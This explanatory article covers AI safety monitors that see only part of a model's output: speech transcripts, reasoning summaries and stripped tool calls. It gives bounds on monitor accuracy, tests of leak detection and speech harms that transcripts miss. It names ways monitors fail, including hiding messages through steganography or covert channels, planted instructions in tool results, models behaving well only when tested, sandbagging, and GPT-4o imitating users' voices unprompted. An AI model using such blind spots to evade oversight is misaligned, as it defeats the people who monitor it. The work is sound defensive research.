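# Safety monitors that see only part of an AI model's output

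## What does a safety monitor see, and what does it leave out?

Companies that run AI models use safety monitors to check much of what the models produce, either before it reaches anyone or soon afterwards. A monitor may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories such as "violent" or "harmless") or a second language model. It reads a record of the output and decides whether to flag or block it. That record often contains less than the output. For example, a monitor may get a transcript of what a model said aloud to a caller, or a one-paragraph summary of pages of a model's reasoning.

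Voice assistants are the clearest example of a monitor receiving only part of a model's output. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model's safety document, describes how the company added spoken conversation and ran its existing text moderation classifier on transcripts of the model's speech. The system blocks a reply if the classifier flags the transcript as harmful. Suppose the assistant gives a caller a politely worded reply in a menacing tone, with gunfire in the background. The caller hears all of it, but the classifier receives only the polite words. OpenAI acknowledged that a transcript may not capture background noises, sound effects or an unexpected voice. To detect unexpected voices, it built a separate classifier that analyzes the audio and stops the reply if the speaker no longer matches the approved preset.

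Four terms make such cases easier to compare. The *full output* is everything a model emits, including tokens, sound, pixels, formatting and timing. The *view* is the reduced version that the monitor receives, here the transcript. The *residue* is the part of the full output that is missing from the view, here the tone and the gunfire. The *recipient* is the person, program or other model that acts on the output, here the caller. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines the view as a function V(e, τ), the part of a record τ that an actor e can see. There, the user and the AI agent see the whole history, other parties see only messages they sent or received, and the designer of a monitor may choose to narrow the monitor's view further.

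Checking the transcript is still common. In OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a guide for outside developers, safety checks run on the transcript of the reply, by default every 100 characters and once more at the end. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers the newer ChatGPT voice models, describes checks that run during the conversation and can interrupt the speech. It does not specify whether those checks work on audio or on text.

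### What monitors read, and how to score them

Language models produce text as *tokens*, chunks about the size of a word or part of one, and speech models produce sound in a similar way. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a design in which one component (the "Thinker") writes text and another (the "Talker") generates speech tokens, which a small network turns into a waveform. The split lets a safety filter intervene on the text before the Talker speaks it. It also lets a developer set the style of the audio through separate instructions, which a filter on the text does not cover. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor with the same two-part design.

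Where no such text exists, a monitor depends on automatic transcription. Transcription errors, usually measured by the *word error rate* (the share of words the transcript gets wrong), carry over into the safety check. *AudioGuard* (2026) pairs a transcript classifier with a sound classifier. It trained the transcript classifier partly on text that had been turned into speech and transcribed back, mistakes included, and the classifier's average accuracy on spoken test material rose from 91.7% to 94.8%. Even a perfect transcript would leave out *prosody*, the pitch, loudness, pace and emphasis of speech. In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), a speech model trained without prosody information scored 38.1% on an audio-understanding test, compared with 64.8% for the version that had it.

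Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought* (CoT), before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued that reading this text for signs of intended misbehavior is a promising safety method, but acknowledged that some misbehavior gets past it. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can tell what a system is doing from the available evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform those that see only actions. Monitors are increasingly AI models themselves, and according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organizations and governments already use such monitors during training, testing and deployment.

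Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such monitor, which guards the company's programming agent, Claude Code. An agent acts through *tool calls*, structured commands that run a program, fetch a web page or change a file. The monitor is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether each risky call may run. The system strips out the agent's prose and the results its tools returned, so the monitor sees neither. Auto mode, which uses this monitor, has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

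A monitor can go wrong in two ways. A *miss* lets a bad case through, and a *false alarm* stops a good one. Anthropic reported that its monitor missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions collected from real sessions and raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. A common way to combine the two is balanced accuracy, which Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, defines as follows:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of bad cases flagged + share of good cases passed)

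With Anthropic's rates this gives ½ × (83% + 99.6%), or about 91%. The figure is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different collections and 52 cases is a small sample. Guessing scores 50%, and so does a monitor that approves everything, even though it would be right nearly all the time if bad cases were rare.

Balanced accuracy guards against misleadingly high scores, but it also ignores how rare bad cases are. Suppose ten in 10,000 tool calls were dangerous. A monitor with the rates above would catch about eight of them and stop about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six alarms would be false. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. In Claude Code, a blocked agent usually just tries another approach.

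### The common views

| View | What it drops | Who still receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech transcript | Prosody, the identity of the voice, background sound, pauses | The listener |
| Caption or sampled frames | Visual detail that the caption omits, motion and the frames between samples | The viewer |
| Parsed tool call | The agent's commentary and, in some designs, tool results | The user, who reads the commentary; the agent, which works from both |
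| Reasoning summary | The wording and many of the steps of the full chain of thought | The model itself, in later turns |
| Plain text stripped of formatting | Layout, emphasis, white space, special characters | A reader of the formatted page, or a program that processes the raw text |

Real systems combine these kinds of input. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says that automated checks on Sora 2, which generates video with sound, scan video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts. For still images, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* system card describes a monitor that takes the generated image itself as input, rather than a description of it.

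Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of its developer documentation, explains that developers receive either a summary of the model's reasoning, written by a different model, or no reasoning text at all. No setting returns the raw chain of thought. The developer's software receives the full reasoning only in encrypted form, which it passes back to the model that wrote it so that the model can continue. An outside developer's monitor can therefore see at most the summary. Developers pay for every reasoning token, so the bill gives them some idea of how much text they have not seen.

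### Why designers reduce the output

The most obvious reason a monitor sees only part of a model's output is volume. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic watches for misuse of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. One interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of mixed text and images, and a language model condenses it to a few hundred. A model can then read hundreds of these summaries at once, which reveals patterns that no single interaction shows. For example, thousands of requests to click a button might be a scheme to defraud advertisers, even though one such request might be a routine software test. Anthropic staff compared a sample of summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. Those ratings count only the omissions that a rater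 recognized as important.

Privacy is another reason to use summaries. Sumers and colleagues note that having people read traffic that no classifier has flagged raises privacy concerns, apart from the labor involved. With summaries, reviewers can open a few cited interactions and leave the rest unread, although Anthropic restricts access to the summaries as tightly as to the originals.

A safety monitor has little time to check live conversation. GPT-4o, for example, answers speech in about a third of a second on average. A model usually generates the transcript faster than the audio plays, so a check on the text can often cut off a reply before the user hears the offending part. Some text checks are slower, such as the moderation scores OpenAI offers alongside a generated response. These arrive only once the whole output is complete, even if the application is already showing it piece by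 piece.

Text classifiers are also more developed than those for images and audio. OpenAI's current moderation model scores text in 13 categories of harm and images in six of them, and it does not accept audio. When the company tested GPT-4o's speech, it reused its existing text datasets and tools by converting written test questions into audio and scoring the words in the model's replies. OpenAI expected the conversion to garble text that relies on white space or symbols for its layout, so it avoided or reworked such questions.

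With agents, there is a reason to limit what the monitor sees besides saving resources. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into approving something, and removes tool results because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. In its tests, including this material made the monitor worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions. A monitor that saw only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Showing the monitor more therefore doesn't always help, and the effect depends heavily on what is added. Anthropic later cut the misses on a set of synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%, mainly by giving the monitor more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public.

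### Absent, unreadable or never emitted

A monitor may miss something because the content was absent from its view. Two different outputs then produce the same view, so even a highly skilled monitor can't distinguish them. *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), a test environment for shopping agents, counted such cases by planting errors in the records of runs and checking which remained visible under different views. Twelve were invisible when the view showed only the agent's final action. Nine of these were stale, repeated or wrongly ordered events that ended in the correct final action, and they were visible in a fuller trace. The other three, arithmetic errors in a merchant's price quote, were invisible in that trace too.

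A monitor can also receive content that it can't assess. If a developer sends OpenAI's moderation model a hateful picture with no accompanying text, the model returns a hate score of 0 because that category covers only text. This score looks the same as the score for a harmless input. Language-model monitors have a milder form of the problem, in which they can read the evidence but don't use it. Xu measures this separately from failures caused by information missing from the input. The distinction determines what to fix, because giving a monitor more input doesn't help if it can't interpret what it already has.

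A model can also reach a decision in its internal computation without writing down the considerations behind it. These considerations are not residue in the sense used here, because even a perfect copy of the full output would not contain them. Finding them means examining the model's internal state, or getting the model to put more of its reasoning into words.

### What the recipient gets that the monitor does not

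The part of an output that a monitor doesn't see matters most when it reaches a recipient who can act on it. The caller in the opening example hears the tone, which the classifier never receives. A program that runs an agent's command receives only the command, so commentary the monitor didn't see has no effect on it. But a false explanation in that commentary may lead the user to trust a bad result.

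The agent is also a recipient. It reads the tool results that Claude Code's monitor does not, and an instruction planted in one of them can change what the agent does next. Anthropic therefore runs a second check that scans tool results before the agent reads them. Comparing the monitor's view with each recipient's is useful in practice because one output may have several recipients, and each may get a different part of what the monitor lacks.

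System design can change which part of the output a monitor misses without letting it see everything. OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide contrasts models that handle live audio directly with a chained pipeline, in which one program transcribes the caller, a text model writes the answer and another program reads it aloud. In the chained version, a policy check can examine the exact words of the answer before anyone hears them, so it doesn't rely on a transcript of the answer that could be wrong. But the speech is generated after the check, so the check doesn't cover the voice the caller hears.

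### Accidental loss and deliberate concealment

Most of the losses so far are ones that designers chose, but others are faults. In a *Bug Report* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user of the gpt-realtime-2 voice model describes a shopping assistant that was listing protection plans for a customer in June 2026 when it began talking about canceling a subscription and gave an expiry date that nobody had mentioned. The logged transcript broke off at the word "I" just before the change of subject, with no error signal, so the log looked like an ordinary sales conversation. The user saw this two or three times in about two weeks of testing. This is only one developer's account, but the failure is a problem for anyone relying on logs, because the missing words were the ones worth checking. OpenAI's developer toolkit does not store audio in its local history unless the developer turns that on, so there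 may be no recording to compare with the transcript.

Written records have similar faults. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) describes software that compiles an agent's full log into different views for different readers. An early version labeled a store of facts "complete list" after discarding some of its entries, so a reader of that view had no reason to look for more.

To conceal information deliberately, a model has to put it where the monitor will not find it but a recipient can still recover it. *Steganography*, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking content, is the classic form. A *covert channel* uses a feature not meant for communication, such as the timing of replies. A broken transcript is not evidence of either, however much information is missing. To demonstrate concealment, an experiment has to show that the recipient recovers the message more often than chance while a monitor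 with a specified view of the output does not detect it.

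## How well can any monitor do from a partial view?

A stronger monitor that reads the same transcript as a weaker one has no more evidence about the case. How much it helps depends on how much the transcripts of harmful and harmless cases tend to differ. Information theory and statistics set a limit on how accurately any monitor can distinguish the two, whether it is a person, a classifier or a language model. In controlled tests, this limit can be used to measure how much of a monitor's shortfall comes from missing evidence.

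### Processing cannot add missing evidence

If a voice assistant says the same polite sentence to two callers, once warmly and once as a threat, the transcripts are identical. Even an expert could not tell which reply was the threat by translating, summarizing or studying the transcripts.

The general rule is the *data-processing inequality*. Let Y stand for whether a case is harmful, T for the full output, V for the view and D for the monitor's decision. If the view depends only on the output, and the decision depends only on the view, then

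I(Y; D) ≤ I(Y; V) ≤ I(Y; T)

where I(A; B), the *mutual information*, measures how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A. Each step can keep the information about harm or lose some of it, but cannot add any. Some reductions lose nothing relevant. A transcript is enough to catch an assistant reading out a stolen password, whatever its tone.

A monitor's general knowledge, such as what threats usually sound like, helps it interpret what it sees but adds no evidence about the particular case. Looking up the caller's account history would add evidence, because the history is a new input. A wider view can't lower the best achievable score, since a monitor could always ignore the extra material. Real monitors don't always do so, which is why Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code did worse when it also read the agent's prose.

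### The highest possible score

To turn this rule into a limit on accuracy, one needs a measure of how different the harmful and harmless views are. Let P₀(v) be the share of harmless cases that produce the view v, and P₁(v) the share of harmful cases that do. The *total variation distance* between them is

TV(P₀, P₁) = ½ × the sum over all views of |P₀(v) − P₁(v)|

The total variation distance between P₀ and P₁ is 0 when every view is equally common in both groups and 1 when no view occurs in both. It also equals the largest difference between P₀(A) and P₁(A) over all sets of views A. The invented figures below show the calculation for an assistant whose harmful replies are menacing mainly in tone.

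| Wording of the transcript | Share of harmless replies | Share of menacing replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Neutral | 25% | 20% | 5 points |
| Hostile | 5% | 30% | 25 points |

The differences add up to 50 points, so the total variation distance is 0.25.

Xu uses this distance to bound the balanced accuracy of any monitor. Suppose a monitor approves every view in a set A and blocks the rest. It passes a share P₀(A) of the harmless cases and catches a share 1 − P₁(A) of the harmful ones, so

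balanced accuracy = ½ × [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ × [P₀(A) − P₁(A)] ≤ ½ + ½ × TV(P₀, P₁)

The best rule is to block the views that are more common among harmful cases than among harmless ones. In the example, a monitor following this rule blocks hostile transcripts. It passes 95% of the harmless replies and catches 30% of the menacing ones, for an average of 62.5%, which is the limit for a distance of 0.25. Making some decisions at random does not help, because a randomized monitor's score is an average of the scores of several fixed monitors.

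Reducing the view further cannot raise the limit. If a program merged neutral and hostile wording into one label, the distance would fall to 0.20 and the limit to 60%. If tone separated the two kinds of reply perfectly, a monitor with access to the audio could in principle score 100%.

The inequality is a standard result in statistics. Xu contributed tests in which the distance is known exactly, so a monitor's score can be compared with the best possible one. Outside such tests, P₀ and P₁ are usually unknown, and a monitor's score gives only a minimum for the distance between them. For instance, a score of 80% implies a distance of at least 0.6. A score of 50% could mean either that the view lacks the evidence or that the monitor fails to use it.

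### Three reasons for a low score

Xu divides the gap between a monitor's score and 100% into three parts:

1 − balanced accuracy = ½(1 − TV) + ½(TV − TV_H) + (½ + ½TV_H − balanced accuracy)

The *irreducible* part, ½(1 − TV), comes from the overlap between harmful and harmless views, and no monitor can remove it. The *knowledge* part, ½(TV − TV_H), comes from differences between the views that the monitor lacks the background knowledge to use. TV_H is the largest separation that any rule available to monitors with a given background knowledge can achieve. The rest is the *utilization* part, which comes from evidence that the monitor has and could interpret but does not use.

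Xu tested nine language models as monitors of a service that several customers share. In each session, a customer asked for a personal detail and the assistant stated a value. The monitor had to decide whether the value was the customer's own or had leaked from another customer's records. The details came from 40 fields, each with a pool of four interchangeable values. Xu drew two of the four at random and flipped a coin to decide which belonged to the customer. Because a leaked value was exactly as plausible as a correct one, the total variation distance between the two cases was 0 and no monitor could beat 50%.

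Xu then made some of the leaks visible by taking the leaked value from the wrong field, so that a customer who asked for a delivery address might get the blood type "O+". If a share λ of the leaks are visible, the distance is exactly λ. When every leak is visible (λ = 1), a 20-line program that checks whether the value belongs to the requested field scores 100%. The nine models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%.

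In another version, every leaked value had the right type but was one particular value Xu had picked in advance. A monitor given that value would score 100%, but a monitor can't work it out from general knowledge or the 20-line check. The table shows how the shortfall divides in the three versions.

| Test | Limit | Mean score | Irreducible | Knowledge | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable values | 50% | About 50% | 50 points | 0 | About 0 |
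| Value from the wrong field | 100% | 60.9% | 0 | 0 | 39.1 points |
| Secretly chosen value of the right type | 100% | 49.8% | 0 | 50 points | 0.2 points |

When the values came from the wrong field, the models had all the information they needed. Xu tested seven models with and without an added sentence telling the monitor to check whether the stated value was the right kind of thing for the field. The sentence raised the mean score from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to 100%. It did not help when the values were interchangeable (50.3% before, 49.2% after), as the bound requires. Xu does not explain the remaining 16 points, some of which could be due to the models' limited ability.

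The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer systems have long overtaken them, so 60.9% is not an estimate of what current monitors score. Xu found no link between a model's general capability and its shortfall, but with nine models only a strong link would have shown up. The bound still applies to newer monitors because its proof does not depend on how the monitor works.

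Monitors also rarely reported that they could not tell. When Xu let the models answer "cannot verify" on provably undecidable cases, they did so 12.6% of the time on average. An operator who sees only confident verdicts has no warning that the monitor's view is inadequate. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of harmless sessions.

Asking a model whether a view contains enough evidence is also unreliable. In an early version of the test, Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand, and two language models rated all 40 fields impossible to judge from one session. But the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the leak. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings.

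*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) compares the best monitor that reads both the prompt and the model's chain of thought with the best one that reads only the prompt. Reading the chain of thought improves accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)), where X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought, Y is the property being monitored, and I(Y; Z | X) is the information that Z adds about Y once X is known. Accuracy can improve only if the chain of thought is linked to the final answer, but such a link doesn't guarantee an improvement. For example, the chain of thought might reveal which algorithm a program will use without revealing whether the program cheats on its tests.

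Anwar and colleagues trace a real monitor's errors to two sources. The *information gap* is the monitor's failure to predict from the reasoning what the model will do, and the *elicitation error* is its failure to judge that action correctly. They expect elicitation error to be the larger source with current models, which fits the improvement Xu got by specifying what the monitor should check. The information gap could matter more if a model learned to write reasoning that only it could interpret. Using the same model as the monitor would remove that gap but not the elicitation error.

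### Properties that only a comparison reveals

A monitor can't detect some kinds of misbehavior even from the full output of a run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Either offer is fine by itself, since both slots are free. But the choice depends on the confidential reason, so a person who knows the pattern could work that reason out.

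The rule that the assistant breaks concerns pairs of runs:

if request(a) = request(b) and permitted facts(a) = permitted facts(b), then disclosure(a) = disclosure(b)

Computer scientists call a requirement a *2-safety property* if it takes two runs to show a violation. Pandey and colleagues prove from the form of the rule that a monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch any violation. Each run could have come from an assistant that always offers the slot proposed in that run and so leaks nothing. The monitor must therefore approve every run, including both runs in a pair that together show a violation. If it were allowed false alarms, it could catch violations by blocking every proposal made after the assistant has read the calendar, but that would also stop the assistant from doing its job.

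This result rules out only detection without false alarms. Xu's misplaced blood types also depend on another customer's data, yet a single session is usually enough to detect them. One run is useless only when harmful and harmless systems produce the same views equally often.

Pandey and colleagues tested nine models newer than most of Xu's, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models first judged the scheduling assistant's actions one at a time, in ten scenarios repeated three times each. Eight blocked nothing in any of the 30 trials. Kimi-K2.6 blocked something in three, but also in one of 30 harmless trials. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged all 30 pairs and Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17. All nine had blocked every plainly forbidden action, so they were not simply lenient. The paired test included only violations, so it does not give a false-alarm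 rate.

Other concerns also depend on what a model would have done under different conditions, which a single run doesn't show. *Sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, means that a model's answer changes with the opinion the user expressed. Deliberate underperformance on a test means that the model does worse there than it would elsewhere.

### Running the request again

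A monitor can get the missing evidence if someone runs the request again with one thing changed. In Xu's test, the second run kept one customer's request and replaced another customer's data. If the value stated in the answer changed, the answer must have depended on the other customer's data, which it should not have used. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the second run provides new evidence.

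Xu separated the effect of that evidence from the effect of instructions. Some monitors received only the session, some received a second run, and some received the customer's true stored value. Xu tested each kind of monitor with and without a rule on what to compare.

| What the monitor received | Mean score without a rule | Mean score with a rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
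| One run and the true stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Monitors given one run and a rule had to predict the second run, and doing so didn't help. Their predicted value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for picking at random from the four values. They mostly repeated the value they had just read.

Two runs can also agree by chance. If a leaking system draws from n equally likely values, k runs all show the same value with probability n^(1−k). If a monitor blocks whenever any stated values differ and never raises a false alarm, its balanced accuracy is 1 − ½ × n^(1−k). With four possible values, that is 87.5% for two runs and 99.2% for four runs. Xu's monitors scored 88.4% and 99.3%.

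Systems that answer partly at random are harder to test. A scheduling assistant that picks a free slot at random will offer different slots in different runs even if it leaks nothing, so the monitor has to compare how often each answer occurs under each condition. If the private data changes the probability of an answer by ε, detecting the change takes on the order of 1/ε² runs per condition, so a change one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many runs.

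### Choosing what to compare

Private data could show up as a difference between two responses in the value they state, their wording, the order of their items or a detail mentioned in passing. A monitor may miss the leak if it compares only a few of these features, but comparing many will cause false alarms over harmless variation.

Xu's theorem on this trade-off assumes m channels and a leak that affects exactly one of them, channel j with probability p_j. Channel j also differs between two runs for harmless reasons with probability q_j, independently of the other channels. The monitor watches a set of channels and blocks if any of them differs. P is the probability that the leak falls in a watched channel, and β is the probability that no watched channel differs for harmless reasons, which is the product of 1 − q_j over the watched channels.

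A harmless pair passes with probability β. The monitor misses a leak only if it falls outside the watched channels and none of those channels happens to vary, which has probability (1 − P)β. Averaging the two success rates gives

balanced accuracy = ½ × [β + 1 − (1 − P)β] = ½ × (1 + Pβ)

Watching another channel j raises P but lowers β. It improves the score only if p_j(1 − q_j)/q_j is greater than the current P, which favors channels that often carry leaks and seldom vary.

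If all channels are equally likely to carry the leak and each varies harmlessly 10% of the time, watching s of the m channels gives ½ × [1 + (s/m) × 0.9^s]. This is highest when s is 9 or 10, for any m of 10 or more.

With ten channels, a monitor that watches all of them flags every leak but passes only 0.9^10, or 35%, of harmless pairs, for a balanced accuracy of about 67%. With 100 channels, watching ten still passes 35% of harmless pairs but covers only a tenth of the places a leak could be, so balanced accuracy falls to about 52%. The monitor flags 69% of leaks but also 65% of harmless pairs, so an alarm is only weak evidence of a leak. Cutting harmless variation from 10% to 1% per channel would raise the best balanced accuracy for 100 channels to about 68%.

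Xu measured the trade-off by adding a second detail that could also leak to the assistant's answers. Monitors told to compare only the requested field caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but 1.4% of leaks in the added detail, and flagged 0.9% of harmless traffic. Monitors told to block on any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in the added detail but flagged 75.7% of harmless traffic. Balanced accuracy for leaks in the added detail was therefore about 50% for the first instruction and 57% for the second.

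GPT-4o applied the broad rule selectively. It flagged only 6% of harmless traffic but also caught only 40% of the leaks in the added detail, for a balanced accuracy of 67%. A monitor that separates important differences from harmless ones, even imperfectly, can therefore do better than either fixed rule.

A poorly chosen comparison can also produce a convincing false result. Pandey and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 let confidential reasons influence the meeting times it offered, and their first analysis found a statistically significant signal. They then read the raw outputs and found that the model had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their software had counted a word that happened to appear in only one of the two phrasings. When they compared only what the assistant disclosed, they found no leaks in the 80 trials.

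### How much depends on the assumptions

The 52% figure applies only to monitors that block when any watched channel differs. Counting the differences works better. With 100 channels, a harmless pair differs in ten on average, and a leak adds about one more. Blocking when ten or more differ gives a balanced accuracy of about 56%, and no rule based on which channels differ in a single pair can beat that. Comparing more pairs helps a great deal if the leak stays in one channel and shows up every time. Blocking only when the same channel differs in each of four pairs would catch every such leak, with false alarms in about 1% of harmless cases. More pairs don't help if the monitor leaves out the leaking channel.

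The assumption that channels vary independently is doubtful for text. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines reports giving a Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times, with the setting that always picks the most likely token. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens" and eight as "New York City". Once two answers diverge, the text after that point may differ too, so the variation comes in clusters.

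Clustering can make comparison much easier. If all 100 channels in the earlier example varied together in 10% of harmless pairs, a monitor watching every channel would score 95% instead of 52%. But the Qwen answers varied far more often. The most common one appeared only 78 times, so a monitor that required two answers to match exactly would falsely flag at least 92% of harmless pairs.

Much of this noise is avoidable. Thinking Machines traced it to server load, which changes how the system groups its calculations and so how it rounds them. A modified version of the system produced 1,000 identical answers, but in a separate speed test it took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

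Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, tolerate the noise instead. Their checker feeds the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model, with the same random seed, and works out which token the model should have chosen at each position. Over 98% of tokens match, and a mismatch does not affect later positions because the checker always continues from the recorded text. The method can confirm that an answer came from the stated model and settings. It cannot show whether private data in the input influenced the answer, because that requires a run with the data changed and the checker uses the original input.

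The bound gives the harmful and harmless groups equal weight, however rare harmful cases are. If one in 100 replies in the earlier voice example were menacing, then out of every 10,000 replies, blocking hostile transcripts would stop 30 menacing ones and 495 harmless ones, so approving everything would produce fewer mistakes. If the total variation distance is 0, the weights don't affect detection, because every view is equally likely to come from a harmful case.

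Xu's leaks were synthetic, but a partial check with real software gave similar results. Xu exploited a known flaw that could make a production AI server deliver one customer's stored data to another, though the data still came from the artificial pools. Monitors scored 51.0% with one run, 63.5% with two, and 92.6% with two runs and a comparison rule.

A second run helped less reliably on other tasks. For sycophancy, monitors with two runs and a rule averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%, and GPT-4o did worse with the rule than without it. In long sessions with tool calls, two of seven models lost up to 39 points as sessions grew from two turns to 64, while the other five stayed about the same or improved.

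Re-running also requires that someone can change the relevant data and run the system again. If the system can recognize a test, it may behave well in the extra runs and leak in ordinary use.

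## What harm can a voice carry that its transcript does not?

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024, it checked most of the model's speech as text, except for a few things that only the sound reveals. It built filters to block music and checked the audio itself for unexpected voices. In testing, the model had occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. The voice check caught every meaningful departure from the approved voices in OpenAI's internal tests, and about 4% of its alarms in English conversations were false.

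For other risks, OpenAI relied on transcripts. It restricted erotic and violent speech because hearing such material may affect people more strongly than reading it, but its filter checked a transcript of the user's words for these requests. OpenAI also ran its standard safety tests on GPT-4o's spoken and written answers, and rated 93% of the spoken answers and 95% of the written ones as not unsafe. A text classifier graded transcripts of the spoken answers, so the comparison shows that the model's refusals carried over to speech, but not whether any of the answers sounded threatening.

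OpenAI's later documents on voice, described earlier, don't settle how much of this has changed.

### How much of speech is words

Comparing bit rates gives a rough idea of how much a transcript leaves out. A *codec* is a program that compresses sound and rebuilds it. Mimi, the codec that the French laboratory Kyutai developed for its voice model Moshi, turns each second of speech into 12.5 frames of eight tokens. Each token is one of 2,048 possibilities, which takes 11 bits to specify, so the bit rate is

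12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits per second

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency*, compared 17 languages and estimated that speakers convey about 39 bits of linguistic information per second. That is about 4% of the bits even in this heavily compressed form, and about 0.01% of the bits in an uncompressed recording with 24,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample.

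Most of the remainder is irrelevant to safety monitoring. Much of it describes things that stay the same throughout a call, such as the speaker's voice and the echo of the room, or fine detail that no listener would notice. A second of speech also carries fewer than 1,100 bits of information, because some tokens are much more likely than others.

Every recording has room for hidden content, even one of a parent reading a bedtime story, so that room isn't evidence that a recording contains a secret message.

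The amount of information a transcript leaves out is also a poor guide to how dangerous the omission is. Whether a sentence is a joke or a threat is a single bit of information, and that bit may be in the sound but not in the words. The general bound on accuracy implies that a transcript monitor can distinguish harmful from harmless speech only to the extent that their transcripts differ.

### Harms in the delivery

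A sentence such as "I feel so good" can be sincere, bitter or mocking, depending on how someone says it. *Towards Probing Speech-Specific Risks in Large Multimodal Models* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) lists harms that depend on delivery, including sarcasm and threats expressed through tone, mocking imitations of a group's voice or accent, and replies that are demeaning because of who is listening.

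To test whether AI models could detect such harms, Yang and colleagues used synthetic voices to record 180 short texts in harmful and harmless versions, making 1,800 clips in total. In the sarcasm clips, the speaker sounds either angry and mocking or happy and excited. In the clips about age, a young speaker gives the same reply either to an elderly person or to another young person. The two versions of each text have the same words, so a monitor that reads only the transcripts cannot score above 50%.

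The models in the test received the audio, but most of them did little better. The best result for sarcasm was 77%, from Qwen-Audio-Chat, and the best for age bias was 55%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored close to 50% overall. All of these models are now old. The test also left out threats and imitations, partly because the safeguards on speech generators prevented the researchers from making those clips.

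*AudioGuard* introduced a larger test set, AudioSafetyBench, based on the policies of more than 20 platforms, including Spotify, Zoom and Discord. It adds cloned voices, children's voices and sounds other than speech. The table combines examples from both lists.

| Harm | What the listener hears | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tone | Praise in an angry, mocking voice | Praise |
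| Cloned voice | A public figure making a false claim | A false claim by an unidentified speaker |
| Child's voice | A child saying something sexual | Sexual words, with no sign of the speaker's age |
| Other sounds | Gunfire, a scream or sexual sounds | Usually nothing |
| Demeaning reply | Someone talking down to an elderly person | An ordinary reply |

Some speech is harmful only because of the combination of voice and words. A platform might allow an adult voice to read an erotic story and a child's voice to read a fairy tale, but not a child's voice to read the erotic story. A monitor that sees only the transcript could prevent that only by blocking every erotic story, including those the platform allows.

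AudioSafetyBench can't show how common such harms are, because it includes an unsafe clip only if ordinary transcript moderation missed it and human reviewers still considered it a clear violation. The harm in a missed clip may also be in its words. The transcript classifier in *AudioGuard* later sorted 94% of the speech clips correctly into safe and unsafe content, so a better monitor could often find the problem in the same text.

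Researchers also produced the harmful clips in both collections deliberately, so the clips show what speech generators can be made to do, but not how often a voice assistant does it unprompted. GPT-4o's imitation of its users is stronger evidence on that point because nobody was trying to cause it, although OpenAI says only that it is rare.

A voice might also make false claims more convincing. People who tested GPT-4o for OpenAI worried that it would do so if the model delivered misinformation with emotion. In a survey experiment with more than 3,800 participants, audio clips of the model shifted political opinions 78% as much as clips of human speakers. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the voice. Doing so would require giving other participants the same words as text.

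### The same model in voice and text

*Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues, 2026) examines how a commercial voice model's delivery changes during a difficult conversation. The researchers wrote 38 scripts in which a user describes a problem such as depression, bereavement or suicidal thoughts. Over seven turns, the user moves from factual questions to personal disclosures, and in the last turn asks for something the model should not offer in place of human help, such as checking in every day or acting as a therapist.

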